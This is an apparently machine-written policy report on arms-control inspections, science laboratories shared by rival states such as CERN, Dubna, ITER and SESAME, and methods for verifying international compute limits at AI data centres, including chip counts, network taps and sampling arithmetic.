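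A state could object to individual inspectors, but it had no general right to refuse a routine visit to a listed site. It could keep inspectors out of unlisted sites, because neither the INF Treaty nor New START provided for challenge inspections there.

Inspectors reported to their own governments, not to an international body. Host countries protected their secrets by covering sensitive items, escorting inspectors and limiting their equipment. The public received only summary figures, so other countries had to trust the two governments on most of the details.

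Complaints about compliance went to commissions made up of the two governments, so no neutral party could rule against a government that disagreed. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, and New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that normally met twice a year. These worked well enough for technical matters, but a dispute over converted American weapons under New START was harder to resolve. The United States had changed some submarine launch tubes and bombers so that they no longer counted as nuclear, and Russia complained that it could not verify that the changes were permanent. The United States replied that the treaty did not require them to be permanent, and by 2019 the commission had still not settled the matter.

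The INF Treaty's commission could not resolve a more serious dispute. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and no outside body could examine the evidence and rule on it. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing Russia's breach. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) recounts.

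### What reciprocity could not survive

Reciprocity gave each side a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because its own inspectors would soon be in the same position. It worked between governments that distrusted each other, and it kept working for years after relations began to deteriorate. Under the INF Treaty, it also helped remove an entire class of missiles.

Verification depended on both countries still valuing the exchange. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the war in Ukraine made inspections more dangerous for Russia, because the United States was arming Ukraine, which was attacking Russian bases. The war also made Russia less willing to cooperate with the United States on anything else. Once Russia stopped sending data, reciprocity gave the United States a reason to stop too.

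An international secretariat probably could not have kept Russia's bases open to inspectors during a war, since the IAEA has lost access to most of Iran's nuclear sites even though its staff are independent. It might still have offered a neutral channel for data.

The United States and Russia still have officers and procedures from three decades of inspections. China has never joined a bilateral nuclear treaty of this kind, so it would have to build that experience from the beginning. When Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

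## Physics laboratories shared by rival states: CERN, Dubna, SESAME and ITER

Physicists from Western Europe were working at a Soviet accelerator south of Moscow twenty years before American inspectors moved to Votkinsk. They were there to do research, not to verify a treaty. Some proposals for AI are modeled on laboratories of this kind because scientists from rival states have worked together in them for decades.

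### CERN's rules

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, studies the smallest particles of matter by colliding them at almost the speed of light. Twelve European states founded it in the early 1950s, partly to share the growing cost of such research. They included West Germany and several countries that Germany had occupied less than ten years earlier. People often describe CERN's founding as the birth of modern science diplomacy, but Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) argues that states had used science in their foreign relations long before.

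CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out "work for military requirements" and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A state therefore had little reason to spy at CERN or to keep a rival's scientists out. The members did not open their own laboratories to each other, though. Under the Convention, a state may withhold any information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

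A Council of the member states governs CERN. Each state has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions require a simple majority of the states that vote, the budget requires two-thirds, and admitting a new member requires the approval of every existing member. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and Serbia less than 1%. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

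CERN employs the people who build and run its accelerators. Like the IAEA's inspectors, they may not take instructions from any government. Most of the scientists who do experiments at CERN are visitors whose home universities or institutes still pay them. These visitors are under the authority of CERN's Director-General while they work there. About 12,000 scientists from more than 110 countries work with CERN, according to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024).

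This arrangement lets a country take part in the research without joining CERN. Russia, for example, was only an observer. It had no vote and paid nothing into CERN's general budget, as T-invariant's *Window to the West* (2024) explains, but its institutes supplied money and equipment for particular experiments. CERN could later end Russia's participation by ending their agreement, without dismissing any CERN staff. The host countries also have some control over visitors, because the Convention leaves each state's immigration laws in force.

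### The rival institute at Dubna

In March 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other communist states, including China and North Korea, agreed to create the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), as Europhysics News recounts. The institute, at Dubna, about 130 km north of Moscow, was the Soviet bloc's response to CERN. Like CERN, it has a governing committee of representatives from its member states. But Russia now dominates the institute, supplying nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees, according to figures cited in Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

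CERN and Dubna started working together in 1957. They exchanged staff and equipment throughout the Cold War, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015).

Dubna's early history shows how easily a scientist could move from open research to weapons. The Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang led a team there that discovered a particle, the anti-sigma-minus hyperon. He returned to China at the end of 1960 and soon joined its nuclear weapons programme, becoming one of its leading scientists. He was already an accomplished physicist before he went to Dubna, so he did not owe all his expertise to the institute. But its rule that research must be peaceful did not stop its scientists from using their experience in weapons work elsewhere.

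### Western teams at Serpukhov

In October 1967 a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov reached an energy of 76 gigaelectronvolts, more than twice that of any other in the world. Western European physicists wanted to use it, and the Soviet Union wanted Western equipment for its experiments.

Under an agreement signed that July, CERN designed and built a system to extract the beam from the accelerator, along with a device to separate particles by type. Under its own earlier agreement, made in 1966, France supplied Mirabelle, a large tank of liquid hydrogen in which passing particles left visible tracks. The Soviet side provided the accelerator and the experimental halls. A joint scientific committee reviewed the programme, and mixed teams prepared and ran the experiments, according to CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003).

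The arrangement gave Western physicists access to experiments they could not do at home. One mixed team measured how likely particles called K⁺ mesons were to interact with protons. Physicists had expected the probability to level off at high energies, but it rose by a few per cent, a result that became known as the "Serpukhov effect". Neither side had much reason to keep it secret, or could have done so for long. Scientists discussed it at international conferences, and later experiments at CERN and at Fermilab in the United States confirmed it.

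Computers were more sensitive. When the British company ICL wanted to sell two large computers to the Serpukhov institute around 1970, the United States feared that Soviet weapons designers might use them. It agreed to the sale only with safeguards on their use. The physics agreement contained no such checks. An AI agreement has to deal with the same problem, since a chip that analyses particle collisions can also train an AI model.

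The governments also had political motives. *The Case of the CERN–Serpukhov Collaboration* describes Western Europe as wanting to free itself from American influence in science and politics. Supplying equipment to Serpukhov helped it do so.

### CERN's break with Russia

Russian institutes later helped to build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27 km ring-shaped accelerator. Workers melted down more than a million brass shell casings from old Soviet navy stocks to make parts for one of its detectors. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, including several hundred affiliated with Dubna.

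On 8 March 2022 CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and barred new projects with Russian institutes. Later that month it stopped these institutes from adding scientists to CERN's experiments. It then had to decide whether to let its five-year cooperation agreement with Russia continue, because the agreement would renew automatically unless one side gave six months' notice.

Ending the agreement required the votes of two-thirds of the Council's 23 member states, or 16, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote to continue. In a secret ballot on 15 December 2023, 17 states voted to end it. The Geneva Observer, which learned the result from unnamed sources, reported that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained.

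CERN ended its cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November. The break applied to institutes rather than nationalities, so Russian scientists could stay if they found a position at an institute elsewhere (CERN, 2023). About 90 had done so by the end of 2024.

Counts of the scientists affected vary because many had already left or changed institutes. In August 2023 CERN told its members that about 850 Russian and Belarusian scientists were still working with it, but by the December vote the number had fallen to about 500. In September 2024 CERN's spokesman said fewer than 500 people at Russian institutes would have to stop, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their theses.

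CERN also had to replace 50 million Swiss francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised, and 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments. It had warned its members that 55 of the scientists were "mission critical" for the Large Hadron Collider. The experimental teams spent the months before the break passing their work on to others.

Critics of the decision argued that CERN had damaged its reputation as a place where scientists could work together whatever their governments did. CERN had sanctioned a country only once before, when it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia in 1992 after a UN Security Council resolution, and had not sanctioned the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. The physicist John Ellis, who had worked at CERN for 38 years, complained to The Geneva Observer that "peaceful scientific collaboration can now be terminated for political reasons". Others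 warned that China and other non-European countries might hesitate to invest in projects they could later be excluded from.

Supporters replied that Russian institutes had endorsed the war and that some of them worked for the armed forces. Gerson Sher, who spent decades promoting American–Soviet scientific cooperation, told Physics Today that cooperation with Russia would resume after the war, but that Ukraine was "a hot war", unlike the Cold War.

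*CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (World Nuclear News, 2024) reported that Russia's government called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable". But Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads Russia's largest nuclear research centre, described the scientists returning to Russia as a "gift". In February 2026 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that a programme to find them jobs would start that year. Some opponents of CERN's decision had feared that returning physicists would end up in military research.

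### The exception for Dubna

CERN's separate agreement with the Dubna institute is still in force. It, too, was due to renew automatically for five years in January 2025 unless CERN gave notice by summer 2024. A March 2024 vote to end the agreement fell short of the required two-thirds, and T-invariant reported that Germany's abstention was decisive.

The argument intensified before the next vote in June. Ukraine's representative at CERN, Borys Grynyov, said Russian spies were using the link with Dubna to steal technology for the war. On 13 June President Putin visited the Dubna institute, praised its openness and held a meeting there on Russian technology and security. The Ukrainian physicist Tetiana Hryn'ova pointed out that the institute worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under Western or Japanese sanctions.

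CERN answered that it does only peaceful research and that its links with Dubna were by then largely symbolic. The institute's defenders stressed that it is an international organisation with members besides Russia. The June vote fell short of two-thirds. Only Hungary clearly opposed ending the agreement, and many other countries abstained, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*.

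The same voting rule produced opposite results for Russia and Dubna. Dubna kept its link with CERN because of abstentions and automatic renewal. *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* (Gianotti, 2024) confirmed that the restrictions of March 2022 would stay. Under these restrictions, existing work can continue, but the two laboratories can't start new joint projects, and only scientists already involved may take part.

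The published decisions from CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), held that June, do not mention Russia or Dubna. In 2026, CERN's advice to scientists from Dubna still said that the institute's participation continues. Dubna's institute, JINR, has said that 180 of its employees work for CERN. JINR also signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's main accelerator laboratory in February 2026 (Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress' *JINR–KEK* (2026)).

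### Why Russia is still in ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. Its members want to test whether nuclear fusion, in which hydrogen nuclei merge and release energy, could supply power on a large scale. Gorbachev and Reagan first gave the idea political backing at their Geneva summit in November 1985. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the current agreement in 2006.

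Russia has stayed in ITER throughout the war in Ukraine, even though the European Union has excluded Russian state institutions from its other research programmes. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes this as a dilemma for the EU, which hosts the reactor and pays the largest share of its cost.

ITER's rules do not allow members to expel one another. Removing Russia would also be difficult in practice, because it supplies parts the reactor needs. According to Euronews, these parts include a large magnet coil that shapes the hot gas and devices called gyrotrons that heat it with radio waves.

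The European Union bears 45.6% of ITER's construction costs and each of the other members about 9.1%. Most members pay by building components at home and shipping them to France, and such parts are Russia's main contribution. Each member has its own agency that orders the parts from its own companies. Each also receives a licence to use the technology that the members develop for the project in publicly funded fusion research, so a state that pays about 9.1% of the cost can learn from all of the work.

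Olena Lapenko, an analyst at the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, argues that Russia's membership of ITER gives it access to technology with possible military uses. According to European Pravda's summary of her argument in January 2026, CERN's example shows that institutions could act against Russia if they were willing to take political responsibility. That is partly true, but CERN only had to let an agreement with a non-member expire, whereas ITER's other members would have to change or break its founding treaty to exclude Russia.

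Dividing the construction has made ITER slower and more expensive. Several members wanted their companies to learn to make the most advanced components, so the members split some of these between countries. For example, South Korea is making four of the nine sections of the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, and Europe is making the other five. The staff in France have to fit these pieces together but cannot give orders to the companies that make them.

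In 2022 engineers at ITER found that the edges of some finished reactor sections did not match the design closely enough for welding. They also found cracks in cooling pipes, and the repairs took years. The 2006 plan estimated a cost of about €5 billion and scheduled operations to start in 2016. A 2024 plan schedules research to start in 2034, and estimates of the total cost exceed €20 billion.

The division of work was only partly to blame for this. Nobody had built such a machine before, the pandemic closed factories, and the French nuclear regulator held up assembly. But the members accepted extra cost from the beginning in return for shared knowledge and work for their own industries. A joint AI project that split its hardware or software in this way would probably fall behind a single company, and its members might then be tempted to work alone again.

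### Israel and Iran in one laboratory

SESAME, near Amman in Jordan, uses fast-moving electrons to produce intense light, mostly X-rays, for studying materials, proteins and archaeological finds. When the laboratory opened in 2017, its members were Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus.

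SESAME's founders copied many of CERN's rules. A council of the members governs the laboratory, and several former heads of CERN have chaired the council. Jordan was a suitable host because it promised to admit scientists from every member state. Few other countries in the region could have made that promise to both Israelis and Iranians.

SESAME began in 1997 with a proposal to reuse BESSY I, an accelerator that Germany was about to scrap. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture organisation, helped the governments set up the laboratory in 2004, but it took another 13 years to open, mostly for lack of money. The members chose to build a more powerful ring, using only part of the German machine, and the European Union paid for the ring's magnets through CERN. Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each promised an extra $5 million in 2012, but international sanctions made it hard for Iran to transfer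 its share. In 2013 the laboratory's roof collapsed under snow. Electricity also took up much of the budget until a solar plant opened in 2019.

In 2010, bombs in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists, Masoud Alimohammadi in January and Majid Shahriari in November. Both had taken part in SESAME's work. Iran accused Israel of killing them, and reports linked Shahriari to Iran's nuclear programme. There is no good evidence that they were attacked because of their connection with SESAME. Iran stayed a member, and its representatives continued to sit with Israelis on SESAME's council.

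It is remarkable that Iran could study proteins alongside Israel at SESAME in Jordan while refusing to recognise it, but this shows little about relations between the two governments. The laboratory had no influence over Iran's uranium enrichment and did not stop the two countries from attacking each other in later years. Its modest work may have helped it survive, since neither government would have gained much by leaving.

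### The American–Chinese physics agreement of 1979

The United States and China opened diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. On 31 January, during Deng Xiaoping's visit to Washington, they signed a general agreement on science and technology and a specific one on high-energy physics. The physics agreement set up a joint committee of officials and scientists, which met regularly to choose projects and arrange exchanges.

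At the time, China had no modern particle collider. Physicists at American laboratories trained Chinese colleagues and advised them on what to build. The committee gave China a regular way to ask for such help and the American government a say in what its laboratories offered. China began building the Beijing Electron–Positron Collider in 1984 and produced the first collisions in 1988. American groups later joined the experiments there. In 1993 a data line between the Beijing laboratory and Stanford's accelerator centre gave China one of its first direct links to the internet.

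China owned and ran the collider, so the joint committee avoided ITER's problems of managing a shared machine and dividing up its parts. But this also meant that China could continue without American help. The committee had no right to inspect other Chinese laboratories and did not need one, because the agreement set no limits on either country's research.

### What the laboratories could not verify

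None of these laboratories checked whether a member was keeping its promises about research elsewhere. France, a founding member of CERN, tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960. Sweden, another founding member, worked on one into the 1960s. Their CERN partners had no right to inspect either programme, and nobody expected the laboratory to report on either.

Rival states cooperated on science during the Cold War partly to find out in which fields the other side was advancing, according to the historian Ronald Doel, quoted by Yale Scientific. A visitor can judge how skilled a rival's scientists are and notice which experts have stopped publishing. But a government can choose whom it sends and which buildings it shows, so these impressions are poor evidence of compliance, though they give intelligence agencies useful background.

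The conditions that made CERN easy to share would also be hard to reproduce for AI. A physicist can publish the mass of a particle without helping anyone to attack a neighbour. The weights of an advanced model have immediate commercial value and may have military value. Publishing them would give away the technology that a joint laboratory's members wanted to control, but if the laboratory kept them secret, each member would have reason to suspect the others of making copies.

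### Whether cooperation built trust or followed it

Most of these projects began soon after relations between the governments had improved.

| Cooperation | Political opening | Later crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serpukhov, 1966–67 | French president Charles de Gaulle's visit to Moscow in 1966 | Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 | Joint experiments went ahead |
| US–China physics, 1979 | New diplomatic relations | Killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 | American groups joined the Beijing experiments in the 1990s |
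| ITER, from 1985 | First Reagan–Gorbachev summit | Invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | Russia stayed |
| SESAME, from 1997 | Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians | Killing of two Iranian physicists in 2010 | Iran and Israel stayed |
| CERN and Russia, 1993 agreement | End of the Cold War | Invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | CERN ended the agreement |

The timing suggests that better relations made the laboratories possible, rather than the reverse. Hof, a historian, accepts that CERN's collaborations helped strengthen relations between the states that paid for it, but she also describes the laboratory as an instrument of soft power in Western Europe. Governments had reason to choose physics as a sign of goodwill because it was prestigious and sharing it revealed few secrets.

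The exchange agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in January 1958 is a partial exception. They signed it a few months after the first Soviet satellite had alarmed the United States. It covered science, technology, education and culture, and the two countries kept renewing it through the Cuban missile crisis, as Reinhardt recounts for the Russian International Affairs Council. But both governments already wanted some contact before the exchanges began.

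The better argument for shared laboratories is that they helped sustain cooperation once it had begun. CERN shipped equipment to Serpukhov in July 1968, a month before Soviet tanks entered Prague, and the experiments still went ahead. Once scientists had built something together, both governments had a reason to let them finish. Years of joint work also gave the people involved contacts in the other country.

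Some of those people later helped with arms control. Yevgeny Velikhov, a leading Soviet fusion scientist, promoted the idea that became ITER. In 1986 he also helped American scientists place earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, two years before the official experiments there. The American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised China on its collider and led a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that discussed arms control with Soviet scientists. Their contacts must have made these conversations easier. But Velikhov could not have let Americans in without Gorbachev's support, and Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet nuclear tests for political reasons.

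Friendships among physicists also had little influence in 2022. Hundreds of Russian scientists who worked with CERN signed an open letter against the invasion of Ukraine. Their government ignored them, and the organisers later removed the names to protect the signatories. The heads of many Russian institutes supported the war, which strengthened the argument for cutting ties with those institutes.

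Historians have not settled how much difference the laboratories made. In their study of accelerator agreements, Hof and Panoutsopoulos point to a gap in the research on how these agreements began and spread. Selection bias also complicates the question, because people remember CERN and SESAME more readily than proposals that failed when relations were bad.

The 1979 general science agreement between the United States and China is still in force. When the two governments renewed it in December 2024, they restricted it to basic research. The American government said the agreement would not cover critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

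## What inspectors could check at an AI data centre

No government inspects another's AI data centres, but researchers have spent several years working out how one might, and many of them borrow from nuclear inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. These lessons are useful only if AI chips resemble uranium and plutonium in the ways that matter to an inspector.

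### Chips compared with nuclear material

AI chips resemble nuclear material in ways that would help inspectors take an inventory. Few companies can make the best chips, each chip is a separate object, and a site with 100,000 of them draws about as much power as a small city. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters, and China about 15%. These two governments alone could open about nine-tenths of it to inspectors.

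A trained model is a file that people can copy, whereas each new bomb needs more plutonium, which takes a reactor and a separation plant to make. Gomes notes that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people can run smaller ones on ordinary computers. Inspecting data centres would not stop people from using those.

The IAEA can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, though training has not become cheaper at that rate. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore allow more capable models every year. If the parties lowered the limit to keep up, inspectors would have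 to look for smaller and smaller sites.

Nuclear material has a fairly narrow range of uses, but a bank, a hospital and an army may all use the same hall of AI chips on the same day. An inspector who read the hall's records could learn about all three. Private companies also own most of the chips, so many of the secrets at risk belong to firms that have not signed any treaty.

Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who both study nuclear policy, published a critique based on these differences in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. According to a Russian translation, Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, they argue that states can track nuclear material far better than they can track the components of AI. States also built the bomb themselves and still control it, while AI comes mainly from companies that move faster than regulators. A Romanian summary, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru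 guvernarea IA*, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt models.

LaRoche and Panda also think admirers of the nuclear system give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under American pressure, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway. In a later podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they added that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that the nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

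Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors would count chips, not models. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. Counting chips answers the objection about copying for models that nobody has trained yet, because producing the first copy takes a great many chips. It doesn't help with models already in circulation, or answer the objections about private owners and improving methods.

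Panda thinks verification is one area where the nuclear experience helps. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon note that AI researchers tend to mix IAEA-style inspection with arms-control inspection. Inspectors of American and Chinese data centres would need the IAEA's accounting tools, but the two governments would probably insist on equal rights, as in an arms treaty. Panda and McKeon expect politics to remain the main obstacle, as it has been for nuclear weapons.

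### Ten methods and six layers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists ten methods and groups them by the access each needs. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. Three need on-site inspectors at data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two depend on chips that would report their location or a forbidden use.

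*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, groups verification methods into six "layers": security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In its full form, each layer should be able to verify compliance without the others.

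If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it one time in 64. The layers are unlikely to be fully independent because, for example, whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on whether the people who know about a violation stay loyal to those who ordered it.

| Method | What it could prove | What it could reveal | Readiness |
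|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | A large site exists, and its rough size | Locations, including military ones | In use for other purposes |
| Customs and financial records | Who bought chips and where they went | Suppliers, prices and plans | In use for other purposes |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Anything an insider or a spy can learn | Matters far outside the agreement | Available, with uncertain results |
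| Visits, counts, seals and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Layout, capacity and security | Could start now |
| Interviews and document checks | Whether accounts of the work agree | Research methods | Could start now, with uncertain results |
| Location checks by chips | A chip is roughly where the state says | The general location of each chip | Needs more secure chips |
| Records kept inside chips | Which code and model ran | Potentially everything on the chip | Partly built in, but not secure against a state |
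| Network taps | Traffic matches the declared work | Code and weights, if the device leaks | Prototypes |
| Sensors and reruns | Declared work explains the chips' time | The work that inspectors rerun | Prototypes, with unsolved problems |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups cannot easily train one model together | Very little | Needs small changes to existing technology |

### Evidence from outside

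Infrared images can show the heat of a large site. Electricity data can also indicate how heavily it is used, because a site that drew full power for a month was probably busy throughout. An analyst with an accurate reading could estimate how many operations the chips performed, though Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. They cite as a precedent economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the official growth figures were too high.

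Records of sales and shipments help to show who has the chips. Under an American programme called Blue Lantern, officials check who receives certain arms exports, before and after delivery. Smugglers can evade such controls. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in eight months. American authorities had broken it up by December 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in two months.

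Insiders can report things that no satellite could detect. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported how Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received a total of $83 million after the bank paid $415 million. An engineer who told a foreign inspectorate about a secret training run might instead go to prison for espionage. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest narrow programmes that keep reports out of public view, and discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state.

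*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that better AI analysis of this evidence would detect more violations but also let the inspecting side infer more about matters outside the agreement. The inspected state would then have a stronger reason to limit what it shows.

### Evidence from visits

Visits need little new technology, but inspectors need the right to make them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. One was a confidential inventory of everything in a data centre, from chips and memory to network and cooling equipment. She rated its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to require one. She gave her highest rating to a public database of news, patents, shipping data and similar material, which independent researchers could build without anyone's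 consent.

Seals would be harder to use in a data centre than in a plutonium store, because technicians would often have to break them to replace failed chips. The operator would have to report each replacement, as operators of nuclear plants report changes in their stock of nuclear material. Cameras at the doors would let inspectors compare those reports with the equipment that went in and out.

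Wasil and colleagues also propose visits to AI developers, where inspectors would interview staff, check documents and perhaps review code. If a company has misdescribed a project, its employees may contradict one another. But interviews may also give away research methods, because an operator can't hide what an engineer knows the way it can cover a machine. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple but are unsure how well they would work against convincing liars. They add that better lie detectors might help but could be abused.

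### Devices on and beside the chips

To help verify a chip's location, several servers in known places could each send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within about 1,000 km of the server. These timings are often precise enough to identify the country without revealing the building. The chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem.

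Some chips already have features that could give inspectors more information. "Secure boot" allows a chip to start only with approved software. "Confidential computing" hides the work even from the machine's owner and lets the chip provide evidence of what code it is running. Nvidia's recent AI chips offer confidential computing, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. China would also have to trust features that an American company had designed.

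Devices beside the chips avoid part of this problem because both sides can examine them before use. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange, and software then checks whether the data fit the declared work. The tap would need an information barrier to keep it from passing on what it copies. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of such a device in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

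Power meters help inspectors estimate how much computing the chips could have done, and reruns test whether the logged work is real. The reruns need a small group of chips that both sides trust, because the host must hand over code, data and weights. However, two honest runs of the same program can give slightly different numbers, and nobody can yet estimate precisely how much power a given job should use.

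A simpler approach limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to keep exchanging their adjustments to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is about 200 gigabytes before any compression. A page of the model's output for a user is only a few kilobytes. A slow link can therefore carry the model's answers but would make joint training very inefficient.

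Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow one to everything else. At 40% of an H100's full speed, one such group would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. It could not reach a limit of 10²⁵ in that time, but it could reach 10²⁴ in under eight months. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a link slow enough to stop groups from training together today might not be in a few years.

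Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They assume, pessimistically, that small sites can train together almost as well as one large site, that methods improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for work that an agreement may have to cover. Their scheme needs special hardware in every data centre and a separate data centre, examined by all parties, for sensitive checks. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years of preparation.

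That estimate depends on money and cooperation that governments have not yet committed. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has assessed AI risks for the US government, discussed an emergency halt with Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He said that no technology exists today to confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

### Prototypes in 2026

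On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its own work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. At the time, it was building a pilot system that uses network taps and reruns on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It was also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped.

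In the other project, a startup called Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded "red team" tries to defeat the equipment. It controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This matters because both firms have an interest in showing that verification works.

Amodo says an operator might want to prove, for example, that its chips are only running models and not training them, that the model in use has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following the agreed code and data. Proving each claim requires different equipment, and the company says it needs guidance from governments and AI firms on which claims matter most.

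A rack typically holds a few dozen chips, so a site with 100,000 chips has thousands of racks. A successful test on one rack would show that an inspection method can work, but not that it would still work at a site with many customers, broken parts and a host that may want the inspection to fail.

### A visit to 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has declared a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and, to keep the arithmetic simple, every chip is an H100. At 40% of full speed, the site performs in 30 days

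100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

Before the visit, the operator submits a list with the hall, rack, server and serial number of every chip. The operator also marks any chips that are out for repair, because otherwise a compliant site with 0.5% of its chips under repair would produce one or two false alarms in every 300 checks.

On arrival, the inspectors lock the list and draw 300 entries at random. By the earlier sampling formula, that gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1% are missing. They have to draw individual chips, not whole servers. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so inspectors could check about 300 chips by opening 38 servers, but if the missing chips all came from the same servers, they would have only a 32% chance of finding one. Drawing chips individually means checking almost 300 different servers.

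Inspectors would read each chip's serial number and run a short test calculation, since a label alone doesn't prove that the chip is a working H100. If a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes per chip, five pairs can check 300 chips in ten hours.

One per cent of this site's chips is 1,000 chips, enough to reach the strictest proposed limit in about a month. To find a gap of 0.1% with the same confidence, the team would have to check about 3,000 chips. Electricity data would not make up for a smaller sample, because the site draws about 100 megawatts at a kilowatt per chip, and a 1% error in that reading equals the power use of 1,000 chips.

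The count confirms that the chips are present, but inspectors can't tell from it how they were used. The chips were available for 72 million chip-hours over the month. To rule out a run above a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would need the operator's log to account for about 90% of those chip-hours, or 99% if a developer could spread the run over a year.

Inspectors could also test the log by sampling. They might divide it into slices of 1,000 chip-minutes and rerun 300 of them. If false entries covered 1% of the time, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one. The reruns would take 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the month's computing, and a trusted group of 1,000 chips could finish them in five hours. The main difficulties are that the operator would have to save the state of each job often enough to restart it at the chosen slice, and then trust the inspectors' chips with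 its code and weights.

### Private firms under the Chemical Weapons Convention

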